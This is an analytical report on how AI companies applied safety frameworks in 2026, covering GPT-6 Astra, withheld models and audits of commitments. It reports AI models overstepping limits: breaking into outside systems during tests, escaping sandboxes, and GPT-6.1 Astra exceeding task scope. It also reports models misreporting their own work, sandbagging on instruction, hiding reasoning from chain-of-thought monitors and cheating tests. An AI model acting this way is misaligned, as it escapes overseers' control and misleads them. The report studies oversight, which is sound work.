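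The biggest difference is the evidence. The commission could question the engineers and managers under oath. No outsider has published a comparable account of the Astra launch, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a safety specialist objected and was overruled. Challenger shows how the new structure could fail, but it isn't evidence that the structure already has.

Changing the organization chart may not be enough either. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. An independent reviewer at OpenAI would need a separate budget and a way to reach the board without going through research leadership. The framework does allow staff to complain and the board to reverse decisions, but these are remedies for someone who already believes the normal process has failed.

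### From suspicion to release in four weeks

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the conclusion followed a few days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the model's weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, and call in staff who can interrupt it.

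Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Activities that already met the new requirements could continue.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools.

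The company then described how it responds when its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The monitors alert the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Many safety procedures instead put the burden of proof on the person who wants to stop.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it planned to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. It wanted one approach that covered both training and deployment, and it intended to involve outside organizations. According to The Free Press Journal, the company said its new safety measures were not solely a response to the breach but part of a wider tightening of standards.

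OpenAI had good reason to rewrite the framework, which concentrated on deployment and required little during development until a model became Critical. The breach had shown that a model could do serious damage in a test before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. The timing was still awkward, because OpenAI announced that it would replace its rules while it was applying them to Astra. It did not loosen the written condition before the launch, but the people making the decision knew that the company considered the framework out of date.

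On 28 August, after putting new safety requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later it formally rated Astra as Critical. The strongest evidence came from trials in which experts gave the model a goal and some common tools but no ideas about how to proceed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack. That version of the browser turned out to lack some of its usual protections, so the experts asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra broke through the defences of an operating system within 12 hours.

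The evidence was mixed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited those results in favour of a High rating, but it chose the more serious one. That choice counts against the suspicion that companies avoid findings with inconvenient consequences.

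OpenAI announced on 1 September both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. By then, the finding was less inconvenient than it would have been in early August. The company's admission on 7 August was harder to make because much of its work did not yet meet the new requirements, and OpenAI deserves more credit for that admission than for the formal rating.

On 1 September OpenAI would not say when the model would be widely available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days later. OpenAI's launch announcement said paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get access over the following days, so a Critical model would soon reach a very large number of people.

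Most users could not use the abilities that had made GPT-6 Astra Critical. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that users could get help with defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI had blocked exploit creation. The company's own tests show how much the access tier matters.

| Task in OpenAI's tests | Astra with standard safeguards | Astra with Daybreak Blue access |
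|---|---|---|
| Writing a demonstration exploit to confirm that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulated attacks to test a system's defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

Even with the Daybreak Blue access given to approved defenders, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the tasks in another test, which covered a broad range of advanced hacking requests.

### What the framework required at Critical

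The table sets the April 2025 framework's main provisions for a Critical model against what OpenAI did with Astra.

| April 2025 framework | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | It announced a rewrite on 18 August and released Astra under the existing text |
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | It paused Astra work that did not meet its new requirements and continued work that did. It held back its largest training run until 28 August |
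| Have safeguards during development that sufficiently minimize the risk | It isolated the work, encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all use of Astra with tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use |
| Have safeguards before release that sufficiently minimize the risk | Leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group |

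The halt is the hardest requirement to assess. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. One defence is that OpenAI had only a suspicion on 7 August, and that the framework requires extra safeguards for a model that may be about to reach Critical but does not clearly require a halt. By the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI was already using its chosen safeguards.

That defence fits poorly with OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex, to which it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was High. If it had treated Astra the same way, the duty to halt would have begun on 7 August. OpenAI could reply that the security requirements it imposed that day were the Critical standard, so work that met them could continue. The framework's wording permits this, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. The framework does not set a level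 of detail for the specification or require approval from anyone outside the company.

OpenAI can therefore reasonably argue that it complied, but a reader who took "halt further development" at face value in 2025 would have expected something more drastic. The sentence would have constrained OpenAI much more if the company had written the Critical standard in advance. Instead, OpenAI decided in the same month what the standard was and whether Astra's development met it.

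The framework also has a provision, which has received less attention, on models that can undermine their own safeguards, for instance by deceiving the systems that monitor them. If OpenAI finds such an ability in a High or Critical model, the company's argument for the safeguards has to hold up despite that ability.

When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning, and the monitor missed more of the attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether the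 model would succeed.

This matters because chain-of-thought monitoring is one of the main safeguards OpenAI added for Astra. OpenAI's answer draws on a test it modelled on the Hugging Face breach, in which it gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a decoy within reach. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack on the decoy. Astra also seemed less inclined to misbehave. It never went after the decoy, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of tests.

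The answer is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI designed those tests, and on 9 September it revised the system card to stress that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The UK institute had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent. An independent reviewer might have asked OpenAI to wait for those results. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report may explain why it did not need to wait, but the company published only a summary.

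Astra does better than the earlier launches on the five tests for whether a policy constrained a release. OpenAI had written the threshold in specific terms more than a year in advance. The company says it delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it limited the most dangerous functions. The delays and the monitoring were expensive. The condition stayed in place through the launch, even though OpenAI had announced that the condition would change. Outsiders still cannot check the most important points, including OpenAI's original release date and what the Safety Advisory Group said before leadership decided.

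### Separating the breach, the threshold and the reorganization

OpenAI's later technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 to 13 July, just after news of the reorganization, so the company did not reorganize in response to the breach. It would also be unfair to blame the new structure for a failure that began almost as soon as the structure was announced.

The breach seems to have prompted the most drastic measures. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running its advanced models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. *Path to Astra* also links the two-week training pause to the breach, not to the Critical threshold. The April 2025 framework did not require OpenAI to pause training a model below that threshold when a different model broke out of a test.

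Once OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it also extended monitoring from training and evaluation to all use of the model with tools, and applied its strictest security rules to anything involving Astra. It rated the model publicly and limited access to the model's advanced hacking functions to a small group. The High level already required safeguards against misuse, so some limit on those functions was likely anyway.

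It is harder to say what would have happened without the breach. OpenAI had just spent weeks finding weaknesses in its research systems, so by 7 August it knew what stricter controls should look like and had people working on them. The framework specified when to act, but OpenAI had learned much of what to do from the breach. If Astra had reached the threshold a month before the attack, the company might have adopted milder controls under the same sentence about halting development.

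There is little public evidence that the reorganization improved anything. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to several long-running research efforts, which must have started well before July. OpenAI had also been developing the model's protections against hacking since GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The closest match to Chen's promise is the requirement that Astra models pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely. This gives safety work an early and direct role in that decision, but the requirement followed the breach and the Critical warning as well as the reorganization, so the reorganization may not have prompted it.

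The new structure may have made the response faster. In four weeks, OpenAI changed its research systems, training and product, which required many teams to cooperate, and a single executive for research and safety could have helped with that. But a launch could also move quickly because nobody was in a position to slow it down, and outsiders couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Someone with access to internal records could, if the records showed a case where safety staff demanded a change that researchers resisted, and which side won.

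OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. This matters more here than any statement about reporting lines, because a withheld model would be a better test of the structure than a released one.

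## Models held back in autumn 2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

In the three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all withheld newer models from the public, citing safety. A withheld model can be better evidence for a safety framework than a released one, because the company has given something up. But the decision can be credited to the framework only if the company applied a standard it had already published.

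### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, after the Wall Street Journal reported the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". The model also fell short in how it told users what work it had done.

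An agent stays within scope if it does only what the user asked, with only the permissions the user gave it. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a faulty program. If the agent searches the company's files for an administrator's password to speed up the repair, it has left its scope, even if the repair works. If it then reports only that the program runs again, the user will not know about the search.

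Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding laziness, in which a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The persistence that made it more useful may also have made it more likely to exceed a limit, although Jain did not say this.

No capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers this fault, because none of the three tracked categories measures whether a model respects a user's instructions. The framework also lists research categories: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI says these areas could pose severe risks but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Exceeding a user's permission is related to some of them, but none has a High or Critical level that could stop a launch.

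The framework might still have applied indirectly. GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, and its successor probably was too. If so, OpenAI could release GPT-6.1 Astra only with safeguards that sufficiently minimized the risk, including the risk that the model itself would misbehave. It would be much harder to argue that safeguards were sufficient for a model that was very good at hacking and did not reliably respect limits, so the Safety Advisory Group could have objected on those grounds. But Jain attributed the decision to an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" and did not mention a threshold.

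A better match is OpenAI's promise in 2025, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. Those reasons cover a model that oversteps its task and reports badly on its own work. OpenAI had therefore published this type of reason more than a year in advance, but it did so outside its safety framework and didn't set a score that a model had to reach.

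OpenAI was also under other pressure to hold the model back. The week before, it had disclosed that its models had accessed public information on the websites of two US government agencies. Executives from several AI companies, including OpenAI, were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority that week would have been embarrassing, whatever the company's policy required. But Jain named a specific fault, so publicity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

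Jain did not announce a substitute, and customers still had GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether its own staff continued to use GPT-6.1 Astra, or with what restrictions, so the unreleased model could have sat unused or been used every day by hundreds of engineers.

### OpenAI's reviews at three stages

In its 18 November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI names GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back and explains how it now reviews models before they get more access. It divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review to advance to the next stage.

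During research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it restricts what the model can reach. It runs the model in a sandbox, a sealed environment with few permissions, and separates that environment from the underlying computer. Network barriers cut off the whole computing cluster from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack this system by trying to get online, break out or contact other agents they should be isolated from.

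The isolation had already failed at least once since the Hugging Face breach. A model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to get limited internet access on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. If it stopped immediately, the halt was still under way when the company announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

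OpenAI has also built what it calls a control room, which can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of a command. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own way to stop a job.

Once a model enters internal deployment, staff can give it access to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment, controls in the surrounding system, and monitors that look for attempts to evade restrictions or send sensitive data to the wrong place. External deployment also gives people and organizations outside the company access to the model.

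At each stage OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". Considering access makes sense, because a model that is harmless in a sealed environment may be dangerous with access to a company's code. But reviewers must still decide how much protection is enough, as they must under the 2025 framework's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk.

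The reviewers also consider how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is easier to catch if it writes down its plan to cheat. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to misbehave, GPT-6 Astra could leave much of its plan out of its written reasoning, so the absence of monitor alerts was weaker evidence of safety than with earlier models.

The post also lists safety cases among the company's new processes. On 28 September, the day it confirmed its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI described full safety cases for training as an aspiration. If it now writes them with the rigour it proposed then, reviewers will have a specific argument that they can reject before the model moves on. A safety case written after managers have settled on a date would be much less useful. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

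OpenAI described these stages seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so they were not a published condition for that decision, though they could be for the next model. If OpenAI withholds that model, an outsider would want to know which review it failed and whether the company still let its own staff use it.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google limited the model's release and attributes the decision to safety. In 2025, by contrast, Google gave the "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro to hundreds of millions of people within days.

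On 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and other credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google would have had good reason to be careful with a stronger model 12 days after that disclosure, though the timing alone does not show that the incident led to the restriction.

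Google may have been following a published rule, since its February 2025 framework required a safety case before general availability for any model that reached a capability threshold. If Argon had reached one, Google could have used a limited release to gather evidence while it finished the safety case. But Google might also have limited the release because it was uneasy about the model, even if it had found that Argon crossed no threshold. Outsiders would need Google's threshold findings for Argon, and the date it made them, to tell which explanation is right.

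Google still released other models despite the restriction. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released since mid-October, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Freedom Bunker is a highly opinionated website, so its count warrants some caution. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

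Google gave up less by holding back Argon if it could sell customers something nearly as good a few weeks later. If Neon matched Argon in the abilities that had worried Google, the company must have found better safeguards or changed its mind about the danger. If Neon was weaker in those abilities, Google could have restricted Argon and released Neon under the same standard. A high coding score does not show which is true, because a model that codes well is not necessarily good at breaking into computers.

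### Three separate delays at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies needed to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. Three of those steps were delays, each at a different point in a model's development.

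| Measure | What it affects | Anthropic's reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later start to pretraining, the initial stage of training | The next frontier model | To protect its weights better and improve its alignment | January, at least six weeks late, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Pause in general release | New frontier models, with some launches postponed | The misuse classifiers are not good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers have improved |
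| Delay to full internal deployment | One frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | When Anthropic considers wider use safe enough |

Some news reports combined these measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the six weeks as a delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model, though it also quotes Amodei's separate description of the release pause. The six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic has not begun to train, while the release pause has no fixed length and affects existing models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes between the two.

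The pretraining delay is the most surprising of the three. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it dropped its general promise to hold back models until their protections were ready. The delay came nine months later and was quite similar to what the company had promised. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no specific security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

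The February policy still requires Anthropic to delay if it has a highly capable model and is clearly alone in the lead. That clause probably did not apply. Amodei argued that six weeks was a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic could not easily say that while claiming a clear lead.

Amodei explained the release pause by writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He gave a judgement of their quality without naming a score they had to reach, as Anthropic had done when it released Fable 5 in June. Customers therefore cannot tell how much the classifiers must improve before the postponed models can launch. Anthropic may well have a precise internal target, since its staff measure how often the classifiers miss dangerous requests. Publishing a target would help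 outsiders judge the eventual release, although a very detailed one might also help attackers.

The third delay extends a check Anthropic first made in February, when it reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. This time Anthropic restricted internal use while it continued testing and improved its controls. Of the three delays, this one most directly addresses the risk that a model might damage the company's own systems or escape them.

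### What Anthropic still sold, and what the delays cost

Anthropic kept launching products. Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who uses Claude, points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

At least two explanations would reconcile the November launches with a pause on "new frontier models". Anthropic may have begun the pause after 9 November, since Amodei wrote only that it was recent. Or it may regard Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as updates to existing models. OpenAI relied on a similar distinction when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

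The delays used up resources. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects. It had already moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, starting in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), product teams stopped developing new features during the earlier effort, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. That gave managers a strong commercial reason to finish the security work.

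Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reported, so investors did not seem worried. Part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its indexes. The share price is weak evidence either way. A later start to pretraining would reduce sales only when the resulting model came out late, which might be many months away.

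### The dates and the share prospectus

Tech Trenches' main objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the pretraining delay. Outsiders did not see the original plan to begin in November and will not see the training start. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The public could not tell a real delay from one announced for a run that was never going to start on time.

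The best evidence against that suspicion is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In the passages Tech Trenches quotes, Anthropic told investors it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the critic accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something.

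The filing also shows that Anthropic had decided on a delay before the planned start in November and at least five weeks before the essay, so Amodei did not invent it for the announcement. "More than a month" and "at least six weeks" are consistent. The quoted passages mention theft as a reason for the delay, while Amodei also mentions alignment.

The prospectus is much weaker evidence about why Anthropic delayed. Scripps News reports that the company was using the extra time to set up new computing systems with better protection for its model weights. If those systems were running late for ordinary reasons, Anthropic might have had to wait anyway. Dated project plans could show whether the original computers were ready in November and whether Anthropic chose not to use them.

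Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic told investors the delay was a risk, then told everyone else after the share sale that it was responsible leadership. Both descriptions could be true, because a delay made for safety can also lose the company money. The complaint about who sets the standard is stronger. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe it could not do so safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how Anthropic would discover this and then stop. The promise would be much more believable if Anthropic published a list of results that would lead it to stop.

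### Models in use before anyone releases them

A company that decides not to release a model can still use it internally. On 24 November, Axios reported on the debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes the report. Employees were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

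They worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat on tests or get around restrictions, and that advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Sources described tests in which models had become difficult or sometimes impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", a remark also quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

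The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are a small part of either company's staff, so the report does not show how common these opinions were. Both companies published evidence consistent with it, which makes it more credible. OpenAI's own tests had found that GPT-6 Astra could hide its reasoning from a monitor, and six days after the Axios report, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had restricted a model's internal use. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, which is harder for an outsider to check.

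Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that one option under consideration was to offer the most advanced models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would limit what customers could do with them, but the company would still have to train and test the full model. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted this, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

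METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made the same argument almost two years earlier, in January 2025. It explained why testing before release works better for ordinary products than for powerful AI models. A car or a toy mostly endangers the people who buy it, so the manufacturer can test it before selling it. A powerful AI model can endanger the public in three ways while it is still inside the company.

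- **Theft:** someone could steal the weights and use the model without any of the company's product safeguards.
- **Misuse by staff:** employees could use a very powerful model secretly for their own ends.
- **A misaligned model:** an agent could sabotage research, copy its own weights elsewhere or manipulate people, possibly even while the company was still training it.

The risk of theft also makes training harder to undo than a release. A company can withdraw a model that customers misuse, and it can stop staff from using a model if they misuse it. But someone can steal the weights as long as they exist, so the company needs good security before it trains the model. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining until it had protected its weights better closely follows this reasoning.

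The third danger has the most evidence. KTVU's list of incidents includes break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta during tests. Anthropic discovered that Claude had entered three organizations' systems when it reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs afterward. Meta's Muse model got access to the internet because of a mistake in the setup of a cybersecurity test. Even perfect launch reviews at all four companies might not have prevented these break-ins, because the companies did not need a release decision to run the tests.

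Product safeguards did not help much either. Axios reports that Anthropic had intentionally turned off the models' normal cyber safeguards for the tests that went wrong. A company may therefore be testing the most dangerous version of a model while its customers use a much safer one.

The protections that matter at this point are isolation, monitoring and the ability to stop a model quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic built a system that checks a model's actions as it works. If the model seems to be trying to escape or exploit its test environment, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. METR considered testing before release necessary but insufficient. It recommended that developers also test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, and try to forecast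 those abilities before training it.

Keeping a model internal reduces some risks. Criminals without access cannot use it, and a company can monitor a few thousand employees more closely than hundreds of millions of customers. But outsiders learn much less about the model. California's law requires a public report when a model is released, so a model that is never released may never get one. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to cover some internal models, but other developers could keep a stronger model internal for months without the public knowing what it can do.

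OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to customers because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of a task. That fault could do at least as much damage inside OpenAI, where staff may give models access to the company's code and internal infrastructure. The decision does not show whether OpenAI kept the model in a sandbox or had good enough monitoring to allow limited use.

Internal use can also speed up the development of the next model. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend, so that people have time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

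The 14-day rule is more specific than the standards behind the other decisions of that autumn, and Anthropic announced it before applying it to future models. But Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier and whether a project counts as safety research. A team that uses the new model to find faults in its training code, for example, might make the next model both safer and more capable. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches objects that he does not say anyone will verify the 14-day wait or record which jobs used the model. The outside evaluators who already work inside Anthropic could confirm that it had waited if they had access to a log of those jobs.

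## Studies and audits of whether companies keep their commitments

Only someone with access to a company's records can check most promises about launches, such as Anthropic's 14-day rule. Few outsiders have had that access, so researchers have mostly used public material. Some have rated the wording of safety frameworks, and others have counted what companies disclose about their practices. Much less is known about what companies do when a promise would delay or prevent a release.

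### What the frameworks promise

SaferAI, an organization that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

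Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. No company reached 50% in any of the four areas. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. To see what was already feasible, the researchers combined the best scores that any company had achieved on each criterion. The resulting framework would score 54% overall, three times the median, and 75% in governance, where the median was 20%. Companies could close much of that gap without new research, for instance by giving internal auditors a role, which seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention.

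The study's main weakness is that it measures whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could define its capability thresholds clearly, set them far too high, and still score well. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study rates version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% is of little use in judging the policy the company has followed since February 2026.

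Stelling and colleagues also describe how xAI changed its framework around a launch. The draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. A draft isn't binding, and xAI may have had other reasons for the change. But the sequence is what one would expect if xAI had fitted its policy to its model. A score based only on the final text would not reflect the change.

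### What companies disclose

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House from July 2023 onwards. The eight commitments cover practices as well as policies. They divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models before release. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

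The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple scored only 13%, but it had signed a year later than most. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores.

Results also varied widely between commitments:

- **Labelling AI-made images and audio:** 92% on average. Companies that make no such products got the points automatically, and the eight that do make them averaged 84%.
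- **Sharing information about risks:** about 53%, averaged over the commitment's four indicators. Every company belonged to a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing it with the government.
- **Rewarding outsiders who report flaws:** 34%. Half the companies scored zero.
- **Protecting model weights:** 17% according to the paper's abstract and 22.9% according to its results section. The scores listed for individual companies fit the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero.

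A score of zero means the researchers found no public document describing adequate protection of a company's weights, not that the company left them unprotected. A company may have good reasons not to publish details of its defences, since thieves could use them. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

The method can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter rule.

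One indicator, whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, is closely related to who decides on a launch. The researchers took "empowers" to mean giving those teams resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection scored the point, partly because both described safety assessments as part of their process before launch. The evidence ends in December 2024. Three months later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, so a company can have a documented safety step before launch and still fail to keep a related promise.

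### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of powerful AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and governance. They used 37 indicators based on public documents, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey.

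Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law that applies to these companies.

The table includes companies that appear in at least two of the three studies.

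| Company | White House commitments, evidence to December 2024 | Safety frameworks, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

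The percentages in the two middle columns are not comparable, because the White House study's criteria were easier to meet. A company could get a point for one adequate document, whereas SaferAI compared a whole policy with the practices of a nuclear plant. The rankings are more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic are near the top of every column, but Google scores much better on what it discloses than on what its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues attribute its low framework score partly to phrases that leave the company free to decide later.

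The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

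The panel's grading is hard to check because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the averages. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53 and criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Her judgement may be fair, but readers cannot see how much it affected OpenAI's grade. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the index does not cover the government's order against Fable 5, the break-in at Hugging Face or the release of GPT-6 Astra.

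### Why neither kind of evidence shows what a company did

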